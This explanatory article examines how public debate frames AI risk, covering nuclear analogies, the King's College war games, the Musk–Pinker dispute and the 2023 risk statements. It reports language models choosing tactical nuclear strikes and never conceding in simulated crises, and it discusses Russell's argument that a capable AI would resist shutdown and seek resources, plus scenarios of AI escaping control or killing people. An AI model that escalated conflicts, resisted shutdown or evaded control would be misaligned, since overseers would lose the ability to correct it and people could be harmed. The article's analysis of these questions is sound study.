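# How public debate frames AI risk: nuclear comparisons and the confusion of machine learning with general AI

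## What people mean by AI, and what a nuclear comparison claims

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the branch of computing that builds machines to do things for which people need intelligence, such as recognising a face, translating a letter or planning a route. The term also refers to the machines themselves. In public debate about the dangers of AI, politicians, scientists and company heads have often compared it to nuclear weapons, in support of causes as different as an international inspectorate, national research drives and limits on the sale of computer chips. Listeners often cannot tell whether a speaker who says "AI" means a program that millions of people already use or a machine that nobody has built and that would outthink all of them.

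### The vocabulary

Nearly all current AI is built with machine learning. Instead of writing the rules by hand, as in ordinary software, the programmer starts with a model, a mathematical function containing adjustable numbers (a few dozen in simple cases, many billions in the largest), and runs a procedure that changes those numbers until the model's outputs fit a body of data. For example, engineers built software that reads handwritten postcodes by giving it thousands of images of digits labelled with the right answers, without writing rules for recognising each digit.

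Machine learning is a method, while most of the other common terms describe how much a system can do. Narrow AI handles one task or a small range of them. A spam filter, for example, only sorts email. General-purpose AI handles many kinds of task with a single model. OpenAI's GPT-5.2, for example, can draft a contract, correct a computer program or play a head of state in a war game. It is a large language model, meaning a model fitted to an enormous body of text so that it can continue whatever text a user gives it. Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, so the models it covers change every few months. Regulators sometimes define the category by training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model.

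Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that can do most or all mental work as well as people can. A typical example would be a program that could take over any desk job, including one it had never encountered. Definitions differ on how much mental work the AI must be able to do and which people it must match, and researchers who have tried to measure AGI have had to settle those points first. Superintelligence would go beyond AGI. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose book *Superintelligence* (2014) made the term familiar, defines it as an intellect that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of ...". The best-known example is the fictional Skynet, the military network that starts a nuclear war in the *Terminator* films. When the US government ordered the name "Super Intelligence" for AI in 2026, it used the term differently from Bostrom.

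Present harms are damage from AI systems already in use, such as discrimination, fraud or bad medical advice. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects.

### Four questions to ask of "AI is dangerous"

Choosing among these words already steers an argument. The communication scholar Robert Entman gave the usual definition of framing in 1993. To frame, he wrote, is to "select some aspects of a perceived reality and make them more salient", and so to promote one account of the problem, its cause, who is to blame and how to fix it. Before proposing anything, a politician who talks about biased hiring software directs listeners towards audits and discrimination law, while one who talks about superintelligence directs them towards treaties.

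The strength of such effects is less certain. Matthijs Maas, a scholar of AI law, reviews the evidence in the Institute for Law & AI's *AI is Like…* (2023), and one experiment he describes suggests that metaphors have limited influence. In 2011 researchers described crime to some participants as a "beast" and to others as a "virus". The "beast" description led people to favour policing and punishment. The "virus" description moved some participants towards public-health measures, though a smaller majority still chose law and order.

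A statement about AI danger is much less vague once the speaker specifies which system they mean, what harm it could cause, when, and how likely that harm is. The sentence "AI is dangerous" can mean at least these things.

| What the speaker has in mind | Which system | What harm | When | How likely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hiring software turns away qualified applicants | Narrow AI | Discrimination | Now | It happens; people dispute how often |
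| Fraudsters write convincing messages with a chatbot | General-purpose AI | Stolen money | Now | It happens, at a scale that is hard to count |
| Commanders in a crisis follow a language model's bad advice | General-purpose AI | War, possibly nuclear | The coming years | Unknown, with few cases to learn from |
| A machine cleverer than everyone escapes human control | Superintelligence | Extinction | Unknown | Estimates run from almost nil to more than even |

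Suppose a lawyer who handles discrimination cases says that AI is dangerous, and an engineer replies that it is not, meaning that extinction is a fantasy. They could both be right, because the lawyer is asserting the claim in the top row and the engineer is denying the one in the bottom row. Similarly, two people who both call AI dangerous may want different laws, such as an audit of hiring software and a cap on training compute. People contradict each other only if they have the same system, harm and date in mind but disagree about how likely the harm is.

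Conflation means treating different kinds of AI, including existing and hypothetical systems, as one thing because they share a name. It causes harm when people apply evidence about one kind to another. For example, a chatbot's silly mistake today is weak evidence about whether anyone will build a superintelligence, and a program's victory at a board game is weak evidence about whether hiring software treats women fairly.

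### How an analogy works

An analogy maps features of a known case onto features of a new one. Anyone who accepts the mapping can apply conclusions about the known case to the new one. Maas gives an example from copyright law. People suing the makers of the image generators Stable Diffusion and Midjourney called the programs sophisticated collage tools. This mapping pairs a collage's pasted scraps with the training images, which the plaintiffs said the model stores as compressed copies. If it does, the law on copying applies. Some commentators replied that the models store no such copies, and compared them instead to an art inspector who takes every possible measurement of a picture. Under that mapping, training a model either falls outside copyright law or counts as fair use.

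The choice of comparison can therefore determine much of the conclusion. The Institute for Law & AI survey lists 55 analogies for AI. They describe what AI is (a brain, an alien, a black box), how it works (an evolutionary process, "autocomplete on steroids"), how people relate to it (an animal, a slave, a mirror), what it is for (a judge, a companion, the new electricity) and what side effects it has (a pollutant, a driver of catastrophe). Each brings a different policy to mind. "Product" suggests safety standards for goods on sale, and "black box" suggests rules about explanation and accountability. People outside the field use more everyday comparisons. *From tools to thieves* (2025) collected metaphors from the public, who likened AI to an assistant, a brain, a toddler and a know-it-all friend.

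Maas lists nuclear weapons as one example of a "critical strategic asset", a frame that draws attention to geopolitics, races between states and the spread of the technology. He lists AI as a weapon of mass destruction and AI as a driver of existential risk separately. On this sorting, someone who says "nuclear" to convey how many people could die is using a different frame from someone who says it to convey that governments will compete. Maas holds that no analogy is wrong as such, only more or less suitable for a purpose. That seems too generous when an analogy rests on a factual claim, as the collage does, and Maas himself warns of analogies that credit a technology with features it lacks.

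### What a nuclear comparison can claim

A few nuclear facts recur in these arguments. Fissile material is uranium or plutonium that can sustain an explosive chain reaction, and making it is the hardest step in building a bomb. The Manhattan Project was the secret American-led programme that built the first atomic bombs during the Second World War. Deterrence means preventing an attack by threatening retaliation the attacker would not accept. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, most states renounce nuclear weapons in return for access to peaceful nuclear technology and a promise by the five recognised nuclear powers to pursue disarmament. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, promotes peaceful uses of nuclear technology and sends inspectors to check that states do not divert material to weapons.

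"AI is like nuclear weapons" can draw on any of these, but people most often use it to make a separate claim about the size of the harm. The historian Elisabeth Röhrlich, in *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory*, separates specific dangers, such as the use of language models to manipulate voters, from a general worry about AI as a threat to existence comparable to the arrival of the bomb. Two destroyed cities and hundreds of tests established what a nuclear weapon does. For an AI catastrophe of that size, there are no measurements, only arguments and forecasts, which may be good or bad.

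A different claim, about rivalry, is that states will race for AI as they raced for the bomb. This comparison is weak on how strategic value grows with capability. Horowitz and Kahn (2025), in *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance*, write that a state either has nuclear weapons or does not, and that even an old, crude one transforms its position, whereas the strategic value of AI comes by degrees. According to AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026), China has deterred the United States with about 600 warheads against 3,700, or 16 percent as many, but probably no leader would feel safe with 16 percent of a rival's AI capability. If so, an AI race could be harder to stop than the nuclear one, because states would not feel safe settling for a modest capability.

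Other speakers have in mind the control of materials. Inspectors can monitor fissile material because it is scarce and physical, and AI may or may not have an equivalent. *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance* (Vermeer, 2024), a study for the RAND Corporation, a US research institute, argues that this depends on the kind of AI. Systems that threaten broad harm, are expensive to acquire and rely on equipment that outsiders can monitor may suit an international structure like the nuclear one. The study finds internet governance a better model for AI with minimal risks, and the governance of genetic engineering a better model for AI that is both easy to get and very risky. So a nuclear analogy that fits a frontier model in a giant data centre may not fit a program that runs on a laptop.

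The remaining claims concern institutions and people, and speakers easily shift between the two. An interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, whether he worried about ending up like Robert Oppenheimer, the physicist who directed the laboratory that designed the first atomic bombs and was later haunted by the result. According to Horowitz and Kahn, Hassabis answered this question about a scientist's responsibility by calling for an international body to govern AI, with the IAEA as an example. A person can accept one of these claims without accepting the rest. For example, someone could believe that AI researchers bear a responsibility like Oppenheimer's and still think an AI version of the IAEA unworkable.

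### AI compared with the bomb, and AI near the bomb

All of the claims above compare AI to nuclear weapons. A separate set of claims is that people may use AI in the systems and meetings through which they decide whether to fire nuclear weapons. This would be a worry even if AI were nothing like nuclear weapons, just as faulty radar would be.

Writers often compare AI to nuclear weapons and warn in the same piece that the two dangers could combine. *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw*, published by the Modern War Institute, a research centre at the US military academy at West Point, suggests that runaway AI may come to weigh on leaders more heavily than the threat of nuclear annihilation did in the Cold War. It adds that the two dangers may intertwine as AI enters more systems. The comparison concerns future machines, but today's AI is enough for the dangers to intertwine. In *AI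 doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war*, Slovic and Lin (2026) discuss only present AI, which they think could reinforce human blind spots, speed up escalation and overwhelm leaders with information in a crisis.

### The King's College London simulations

In February 2026 *AI Arms and Influence*, a study of language models in imaginary nuclear crises, reached a very large audience. In the study, Kenneth Payne (2026), a professor of strategy at King's College London, had GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers modelled loosely on the early Cold War. Each pair of models met six times and each model played itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

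On each turn, a model wrote an assessment of the situation, then a forecast of the opponent's next move, and then its decision. The decision consisted of a public signal of what it would do and a private action, and the two did not have to match. Both sides moved at the same time, choosing from 30 actions that ranged from complete surrender through protests, conventional fighting and nuclear threats to full strategic nuclear war. The side that chose the more violent action generally gained territory, and a big enough lead won the game outright. An action at the nuclear level also had a 5 to 15 percent chance of accidentally escalating one to three steps beyond what the player chose.

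Tactical nuclear weapons, meant for the battlefield, went off in 20 of the 21 games (95 percent). In 76 percent, at least one side threatened strategic strikes. Full strategic war occurred three times. Gemini chose it once, and in the other two games GPT-5.2 chose a lesser step that the accident rule escalated to full strategic war. No model used any of the eight options for making concessions. GPT-5.2 crossed the tactical threshold in 17 percent of its open-ended games and in every game with a deadline, though Payne notes that the deadlines were tied to particular scenarios, so their effect is hard to isolate.

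The study also gives 95 percent as the share of games in which both sides engaged in nuclear signalling, which covers alerts, posturing and demonstrations. King's College London put the signalling figure in the headline of its press release, *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026), and gave the tactical figure further down, so readers could easily confuse the two. The tactical figure counts any game in which either player used a tactical weapon even once, so the rates for individual models are lower: 86 percent of games for Claude, 79 for Gemini and 64 for GPT-5.2. The rate per move is lower still. According to *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, the study's charts show that even the most aggressive model chose strikes on military facilities, or anything worse, in at most 11 percent of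 its moves.

Most of this was missing from the headlines. Tom's Guide's *We're doomed* said AIs launched nukes "95% of the time", which makes a share of games sound like a share of decisions. New Scientist's headline, repeated in Slashdot's *AIs Can't Stop Recommending Nuclear Strikes In War Game Simulations*, implied that the models were advisers, when they had been playing leaders. *AI Models Consistently Escalate to Nuclear War in Simulated Military Scenarios* (2026), an AI-generated entry in the OECD's register of AI incidents, blurred the difference between battlefield use and all-out war. The New York Post called the models "bloodthirsty" and more willing than humans to start a nuclear war. Payne's games had no human players for comparison, although he does cite an earlier experiment by Max Lamparth and colleagues in which language models acted more aggressively than national security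 experts. Some of the alarm came from Payne himself, who called nuclear use "near-universal" and the results sobering in *Shall we play a game?* (2026), written for general readers.

It is harder to tell what the games reveal about the models. According to the LessWrong critique, accidents in the games could only escalate the conflict, and the published totals mix them with deliberate choices. Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, find Payne more careful than the coverage and suggest the training text as an explanation, since published nuclear strategy has much more about threats and resolve than about backing down. League and Dawson (2026), two analysts at Lawrence Livermore, a US nuclear weapons laboratory, suspect the rules. For *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, they ran a border crisis in which the models set their own aims and wrote their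 own moves. The models avoided war, and did so again after one side received extra tactical weapons. Nuclear weapons were used only when that side was given the explicit goal of settling the dispute on its own terms. League and Dawson say that a few runs of each version prove little, but the results give reason to doubt that 95 percent measures a fixed disposition of language models, since Payne's design rewarded escalation with territory.

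The most direct reply to the headlines was that no state is likely to let a machine decide on a launch. AI Frontiers argues that an enemy could manipulate such a system's inputs, and that nobody has data from a nuclear war to train it on. It also cites US legislation that calls for a human in the loop, and a 2024 agreement between presidents Biden and Xi that AI should never have the authority to launch. A review of more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals from China's military found none for nuclear decisions. The article's main argument is political. Leaders who would not let a machine choose a judge are very unlikely to let one decide to go to war. Payne agrees. "No one is giving a chatbot the keys to missile silos," he told Axios in *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026), but he added that human strategists already use models for advice and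 will do so more.

Sources also disagree about whether leaders would rely on AI for advice. Tong Zhao, a nuclear policy scholar at Princeton whose remarks Common Dreams reported, thinks planners would have stronger reasons to rely on AI when they have very little time. AI Frontiers expects leaders to trust their own judgement over a machine's, but it also warns of the time pressure Zhao describes. Missiles that manoeuvre with the help of AI can get much closer before anyone detects them, which AI Frontiers estimates cuts the time for a human decision from 15–30 minutes to less than ten.

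## Elon Musk and Steven Pinker, 2018: self-driving cars, general AI and nuclear warheads

In August 2014 Elon Musk, who runs the carmaker Tesla and the rocket company SpaceX, recommended Bostrom's *Superintelligence* on Twitter and called AI "potentially more dangerous than nukes". That October he told a symposium at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that AI could be humanity's "biggest existential threat", and asked for international regulation. He also said, in a line that became well known, "With artificial intelligence we are summoning the demon" (Kedmey, 2014). Musk returned to the nuclear comparison in March 2018, during a dispute with the psychologist Steven Pinker over whether the AI in Tesla's cars had anything to do with the AI that Musk feared.

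### Earlier quarrels

Luke Muehlhauser was already complaining about muddled debate in 2014, when he headed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian group that works on the safety of future AI. In *Two mistakes about the threat from artificial intelligence*, published by the World Economic Forum, he wrote that people wrongly thought the worry depended on human-level machines coming soon, or on AI improving exponentially. He expected such machines later than most AI scientists did, but he wanted safety work to start early because he thought it would take several decades.

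Muehlhauser worried about a machine that would make and carry out its own plans to reach an assigned goal, use every resource it could get, and wipe people out as a side effect. He wrote that people also wrongly thought the fear was of a machine that would "wake up" and decide to kill everyone. He distinguished this hypothetical machine from "today's simple AI systems", much as Musk later did in arguing against Pinker. He did not present catastrophe as the expert consensus, and cited a survey in which leading AI scientists gave it an average probability of 8 percent.

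Andrew Ng, then chief scientist at the Chinese search company Baidu, gave the sceptics their best-known line in 2015 when he said that he did not work on stopping AI from turning evil for the same reason that he did not work on overpopulation on Mars. His argument is about timing, and if Muehlhauser was right about the decades of work, a distant danger could still justify starting early. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-author of the leading AI textbook, changed the comparison in *Human Compatible* (2019). In his version, people are already planning to move to Mars, but nobody has thought about what they will breathe.

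In March 2017, according to Clancy (2017), Musk was urging Mark Zuckerberg of Facebook and Larry Page of Alphabet, Google's parent company, to proceed with caution on AI. In July he told a meeting of US state governors that AI was the "greatest risk we face as a civilization", a quote that Morris (2017) led with. About a week later, when a viewer of a live broadcast asked about such warnings, Zuckerberg called them "pretty irresponsible" and said that arguing against AI meant arguing against safer cars and better diagnosis of disease. Musk replied on Twitter that Zuckerberg's understanding of AI was limited. Each could have accepted the other's point, because Zuckerberg was defending programs that steer cars or read scans, while Musk was mostly worried about a machine that nobody had built.

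### The argument about cars

Pinker, who teaches at Harvard, published *Enlightenment Now* in February 2018. In a passage that Popular Science also published as *We’re told to fear robots*, he wrote that several smart people took the danger of AI seriously, "if a bit hypocritically". One was Musk, whose company made self-driving cars and who had called AI "more dangerous than nukes".

Pinker made the charge again that month on *Geek's Guide to the Galaxy*, a podcast carried by the magazine Wired. He said that if Musk were serious, Musk would "stop building those self-driving cars", which Pinker called "the first kind of advanced AI that we're going to see". He pointed out that Musk did not expect his own cars to "make a beeline across sidewalks and parks, mowing people down". Schilling reports in *Elon Musk Fires Back at Harvard Psychologist Steven Pinker* that Pinker also likened the fear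 of AI to fear of the Y2K bug, the date fault that some people expected to cripple computers on 1 January 2000.

Musk replied on Twitter on 27 February that if even Pinker could not tell "functional/narrow AI (eg. car)" from general AI, "humanity is in deep trouble". He wrote that general AI "*literally* has a million times more compute power" and an "open-ended utility function". A utility function is a rule that scores possible outcomes so that a machine can choose the action that should lead to the best score. By "open-ended" Musk presumably meant a goal with no natural stopping point, such as making as much money as possible, whereas a car's job ends when its passenger arrives. The word "literally" was unjustified because general AI did not exist, so nobody could measure its computing power.

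Pinker's argument runs roughly like this:

1. Musk says that AI threatens humanity's survival.
2. Self-driving cars are the first advanced AI.
3. Nobody who believed that a technology threatened humanity's survival would build the first advanced form of it.
4. Musk builds self-driving cars.
5. So Musk does not really believe his warning.

Musk's answer attacks the step from "AI" in line 1 to "AI" in line 2:

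1. The AI in a car is narrow, with one task and a limited goal.
2. The warning is about general AI, with far more computing power and an open-ended goal.
3. So a person can build the car and fear general AI without contradiction.

The press coverage mostly favoured Musk. Morris (2018), in *Elon Musk Blasts Harvard's Steven Pinker*, called Pinker's remark "deeply silly", because even a perfect self-driving car would have nothing like a mind that could decide to harm people. Schilling, a professor of management, explained that narrow programs may improve at their task but cannot change their objective. That is true, but it does not distinguish narrow AI from the machine Muehlhauser described, which would be dangerous because it kept to its objective whatever happened.

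If Pinker meant that harmless self-driving cars are evidence that AI in general is harmless, his argument depends on the two kinds of AI being alike, and Musk's answer refutes it. But Musk could still be a hypocrite if work on cars brings general AI closer, through shared methods, chips or engineers, and there were signs of that at the time. Morris conceded that Tesla's driving software might contribute something to general AI. In 2017 Tesla had hired Andrej Karpathy, a researcher at OpenAI, to run the AI side of that software. A week before Musk's post, OpenAI, which he had helped to found, announced that he was leaving its board to avoid a future conflict with Tesla's growing work on AI.

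Musk's own warnings were also less clearly limited to general AI than his post suggests. Morris notes that Musk had talked about AI controlling weapons and about its use in manipulating information to provoke a war. Morris treats both as risks of general AI, but a narrow program can aim a gun or flood a website with lies. Anyone worried about those dangers has reason to examine narrow AI closely too.

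None of this shows whether AI is dangerous. People may build something they fear because they expect others to build it anyway and want a say in how it is done. Musk gave similar reasons for founding OpenAI. Many physicists at Los Alamos feared the weapon they were building, and their work on it was not evidence that it was safe.

### "Far more dangerous than nukes"

On 11 March 2018, twelve days after his post, Musk took questions at South by Southwest, a festival in Austin, Texas. According to MedCity News' *Elon Musk*, an audience member asked how his view of AI differed from that of the experts. Musk said that self-described experts "think they know more than they do" and disliked the idea of a machine cleverer than themselves.

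Musk cited the pace of progress as evidence that superintelligence was coming fast. In under a year AlphaGo, a Go program from the London company DeepMind, had gone from mediocre play to beating the best humans. Its successor AlphaZero learned by playing against itself. Musk said it could play any game once it had the rules, but DeepMind had trained a separate copy for each of three board games. Musk expected self-driving cars to improve just as fast, and wrongly forecast that by the end of 2019 they would handle essentially all driving and be at least twice as safe as a person. So within two weeks of telling Pinker to keep cars and general AI apart, Musk was using cars and board games as evidence about superintelligence. The inference may be sound, but anyone who makes it has accepted that we can learn something about general AI from narrow AI.

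Musk drew his distinction again on stage. Eurasia Review's *Elon Musk Warns ‘AI Is Far More Dangerous Than Nukes’* reports him saying that narrow AI would cause job losses and produce better weapons but was "not a species-level risk", whereas digital superintelligence was. He then dropped the qualifier and said, according to SecurityBrief Asia's *Musk says AI 'more dangerous than nukes'*, that the danger of AI was "much greater than the danger of nuclear warheads", and that "nobody would suggest that we allow anyone to just build nuclear warheads". He added, "Mark my words: AI is far more dangerous than nukes." Headline writers used that sentence, so people who read only the headline could not know that he had just excluded most of the AI then in existence.

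This debate involves two nuclear comparisons, one about the size of the harm and one about control. Musk could be right that AI is a greater danger than nuclear warheads, but AlphaZero doesn't help settle the question. Pinker ranked the two dangers the other way. In the Popular Science extract, he treats nuclear war as a serious but solvable problem, notes that the world's arsenal has shrunk by 85 percent, and lists conquest by AI among the "more dubious" scenarios.

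Musk asked for far less control than his comparison with nuclear warheads implies. States forbid private warheads altogether, whereas Musk wanted "a public body that has insight and then oversight", which would first learn what developers were doing and then check that they did it safely. Engadget's *Witnessing the Church of Elon Musk* (2018) describes heads nodding around the hall at this proposal, although Musk also complained about overregulation in the same session. He could have made the case without mentioning warheads, since governments already inspect aircraft, medicines and restaurant kitchens, none of which could end civilisation. A listener who thought the ranking absurd could still have supported his public body.

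### Would a cleverer machine want power?

In April Quillette's *Steven Pinker* (2018) put Musk's distinction to Pinker directly. He was unmoved. General AI did not exist, he said, and was "probably an incoherent concept", because intelligence has to be defined relative to particular goals and the knowledge needed to reach them. In any case his argument extended to more powerful systems. It goes like this:

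1. Intelligence is the ability to find means to a goal, and does not supply the goal.
2. Humans combine intelligence with a wish to dominate because natural selection, a competitive process, produced both.
3. Engineers design AI, so it need not have that history.
4. So there is no reason to expect a very intelligent machine to want power.

Jet planes fly better than eagles, Pinker wrote in his book, and nobody expects them to swoop down and carry off cattle.

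Musk's distinction between narrow and general AI does not answer Pinker's doubt. Musk had told him that the machine he feared would be much bigger than a car's computer, but the doubt applies to machines of any size. Musk's phrase "open-ended utility function" comes closer to an answer, if read generously. Muehlhauser had set out the missing step in 2014 by quoting Russell, who argued that any sufficiently capable system will try to keep itself running and to gain resources, "not for their own sake, but to succeed in its assigned task". On this account, Pinker could be right about natural selection and a machine could still resist being switched off, because being off would prevent it from finishing its task.

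Pinker knew this argument and thought it refuted itself. In it, people gifted enough to build an all-powerful machine give it control of the world without testing it, and the machine can rewire brains but misreads a simple instruction. He replied that weighing conflicting aims is part of intelligence, so a system that turned people into paper clips would be "artificially stupid".

That reply is hard to reconcile with Pinker's own starting point, that intelligence does not supply goals. If so, a machine could understand that people object to being turned into paper clips and still give the objection no weight. His point about literal-mindedness is stronger, since a modern chatbot understands that "kill the lights" means to switch them off. His point about testing also stands, but it is a claim about how carefully companies behave, which a definition of intelligence cannot settle.

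The third line of argument has also become harder to defend. Pinker contrasts minds that evolved with machines that engineers design, but machine learning doesn't quite fit either category. Training favours whatever scores well, often on text written by people who want power, and engineers find out only afterwards what the resulting system is like. This does not prove that the system will seek power, but we can no longer rule that out on the grounds that engineers designed it.

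### Rutherford and Szilard

Pinker also appealed to authority, writing that most AI experts were not worried and that, as far as he knew, nobody had a project to build AGI. The second claim was wrong when he made it, because DeepMind's founders had been openly pursuing AGI since 2010. Russell, who discussed the risks with Pinker in the Future of Life Institute's *Steven Pinker and Stuart Russell on the Foundations* (2020), has a well-known answer to the first claim, drawn from nuclear history.

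On 11 September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, the leading nuclear physicist of the day, told a scientific meeting in Leicester that anyone who looked for a source of power in the transformation of atoms was talking "moonshine". Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist living in London, read a report of the speech in the next morning's *Times*. On a walk soon afterwards, he thought of the chain reaction, in which an atom struck by one neutron releases two, each of which can strike another atom, so that the process multiplies. In *Human Compatible*, Russell says that less than a day passed between Rutherford's denial and Szilard's idea. He argues that nobody should bet humanity's future on expert predictions that a breakthrough will not come.

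People remember Rutherford's dismissal because it was wrong. Most physicists also dismissed the 1989 announcement of cold fusion, nuclear energy from a jar at room temperature, but they were right, so nobody cites them as an example of experts' folly. To learn how far to trust such dismissals, someone would have to collect all of them, including the dull correct ones, and count how many failed and how soon, which nobody in this dispute did. The story also makes the refutation seem faster than it was, because Szilard did not know in 1933 which element would work, and the first working reactor was nine years away.

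Russell's single example is still enough to show that something can be possible, and even near, when a leading expert flatly denies it. It does not show how likely AGI is to arrive soon, and it has no bearing on Pinker's doubt about motives.

Sceptics choose their anecdotes too. Pinker cites the Y2K bug, a scare that came to nothing partly because programmers spent years fixing the code. Idle Words' *Superintelligence* (2016), a talk by the programmer Maciej Cegłowski, opens with the physicists who asked in 1945 whether the first atomic test might set the atmosphere on fire. They calculated that the margin of safety was satisfactory, and they were right. But Cegłowski himself says they could trust the answer because the laws of nuclear reactions were fairly well understood. There was no comparable theory of what a superintelligent machine would do. Had the physicists been wrong, nobody would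 have been left to tell the story, so a sample of scares that people survived will always look reassuring.

### After one model could do many things

In 2018 Pinker could fairly call each AI system an "idiot savant". His example was a captioning program that described an impending plane crash as an aeroplane parked on the tarmac. That description no longer fits general-purpose models. When Musk's AI company, xAI, launched Grok 4, Fortune (2025) reported that the model made up an operatic song about Diet Coke and calculated the odds for baseball's World Series. Similar models write software and operate other programs for users.

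Musk's post treated breadth, enormous computing power and an open-ended goal as going together. Grok has the breadth, and xAI trained it on one of the largest collections of chips in the world, but it works on what a user asks and, as far as anyone knows, has no open-ended goal. So a listener can no longer tell from the word "general" whether a system is the kind Musk warned about in 2018. It is more useful to ask how well the system does each sort of task, how long it works without supervision and what it can access during that time. The answers are matters of degree, and researchers still disagree about how to measure generality.

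Musk has continued to divide AI into two kinds. At a closed meeting in September 2023, according to Fortune (2023), he told US senators to worry about "deeper AI" and not about self-driving cars. The reporter took this to mean deep learning, the branch of machine learning that uses many-layered networks. But Tesla's cars run on deep learning, so on that reading they would belong to the kind of AI he was warning about. He more likely meant scale, as he went on to talk about data centres big enough to see from space.

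Musk's defence against the charge of hypocrisy has since weakened. Fortune (2024) reported that in October 2024 he was raising billions of dollars for xAI while putting the chance that AI "goes bad" at 10 to 20 percent. Kumar, Themelis and colleagues quote him predicting early in 2026 that AI might be "smarter than any human by the end of this year". He can no longer use the defence he gave Pinker, that he builds only the harmless kind of AI, though he can still argue that someone careful should be among the builders.

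Pinker has also had to defend his side. In a passage printed in Marginal Revolution's *Steven Pinker on existential risk* (2023), he complained that people who fear AI build a chain of abstract reasoning with "one dubious assumption after another". In September 2026 the blogger Scott Alexander, who puts the chance of extinction by AI at one in five to one in three, challenged him to a public debate. Pinker (2026) declined in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander*, saying such debates are a spectator sport, and repeated that most of the doom scenarios were "preposterous".

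Alexander (2026), in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, disputed the claim that intelligence is not a single quantity that a machine could have more of. He wrote that GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3 in any ordinary sense, and that across generations the models that translate best also write the best sonnets and forecast politics best, often without specific training in those skills. In 2022 Pinker had doubted that larger models would overcome elementary failures such as miscounting three trophies on a table. Alexander pointed out that an unreleased OpenAI model had since solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question about the equations of fluid flow.

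This is strong evidence against the "idiot savant" picture and against Pinker's view that general AI is barely a coherent idea, but it is not evidence about what such a machine would want. In late November, Pinker (2026) replied at length in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, starting from a scenario co-written by Alexander in which an AI kills nearly everyone with engineered diseases. Four days later he appeared on the podcast episode *AI Doomsday Predictions Don’t Add Up* (Shermer, 2026), and the first question in its summary was whether greater intelligence comes with a desire for power.

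## The 2023 statement that ranked AI with pandemics and nuclear war

Musk spoke only for himself when he made his comparison in 2018. On 30 May 2023, the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco, published its *Statement on AI Risk*, signed by several hundred scientists and executives, including the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Apart from a short preamble, the statement is a single 22-word sentence: "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside other ..."

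### The pause letter

Two months earlier, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on large-scale risks, had published a much longer appeal that divided people who worried about AI. *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) asked every AI lab to stop training systems "more powerful than GPT-4", then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. Its signatories called on governments to impose a moratorium if the labs did not agree quickly.

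Staff at the Future of Life Institute wrote the letter after consulting Stuart Russell and the deep-learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio. Its case for a pause rested on four questions about whether we should let machines flood the news with propaganda and untruth, automate away all the jobs, develop nonhuman minds that might replace us, and risk losing control of our civilisation. Machines were already producing propaganda in 2023, while the nonhuman minds were a forecast, so a person could sign out of annoyance at chatbots' falsehoods or out of fear of extinction. The pause suited only the second motive, because it did not remove existing systems. The institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) states that systems already on the market could stay there.

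The letter cited a 2021 paper on the dangers of large language models, known as "Stochastic Parrots" after its description of programs that string words together by probability without understanding them. Gebru, Bender and colleagues (2023), who wrote the paper, criticised the letter in *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*. They agreed with some of its recommendations, such as watermarks to help people recognise machine-made media, but thought "fearmongering and AI hype" about imagined digital minds drowned these out. They said companies were already exploiting workers and taking data without permission, synthetic media was spreading prejudice, and a few people were gathering power. They also objected to the letter's description of AI as an agent, since "accountability properly lies not with the artifacts but with their builders".

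Their claim that the letter addressed none of the present harms was too strong, because it asked for audits and legal liability as well as the watermarks, but they were right about its emphasis. One of them, Margaret Mitchell, made a more practical objection in Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*, saying it was unclear what "more powerful than GPT4" meant. The institute replied that training compute is a good proxy for power, so a pause could apply to training runs above some compute threshold. It also said it cared about present harms and had supported laws against them.

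### How the sentence came about

David Krueger, a machine learning professor at the University of Montreal, later told Canada's parliament that he had initiated the May statement. According to *A.I. Poses 'Risk of Extinction,' Industry Leaders Warn* (Roose, 2023), the Center for AI Safety first showed it to a few well-known experts. One was Geoffrey Hinton, who had shared the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, with Bengio and Yann LeCun, and had just left Google to speak freely about AI. The statement then reached the big labs, where some employees signed. By publication, more than 350 people had signed.

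Dan Hendrycks, the center's director, told Roose that he kept the statement short so that people who disagreed about the specific risks, or about what to do, could still sign. He thought a long list of proposed remedies would have diluted the message. He also called the statement a "coming-out" for industry leaders who had voiced their worries only in private.

The statement succeeded, at least in collecting signatures. Few people at the leading labs had signed the pause letter, and Sam Altman of OpenAI had complained that it lacked "technical nuance about where we need the pause". Fortune pointed out in *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.'s dangers* (2023) that a 22-word statement is hardly more nuanced. But the statement did not commit its signatories to pausing anything, and Altman signed it, as did Demis Hassabis, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Bill Gates. LeCun, then in charge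 of AI research at Meta, did not sign, nor did Meta's other leaders.

### What the signatories agreed to

To agree, the signatories left out much of the answer to the four questions from the beginning of this reference (which system, what harm, when, how likely).

| | Pause letter, March 2023 | Statement, May 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Which system | Models "more powerful than GPT-4" | "AI" |
| What harm | Propaganda, lost jobs, replacement by machines, loss of control | Extinction, with no mechanism |
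| When | Partly now, partly later | No date |
| How likely | No figure | No figure |
| What to do | Pause training for six months; audits, watermarks, liability | Make it a global priority |

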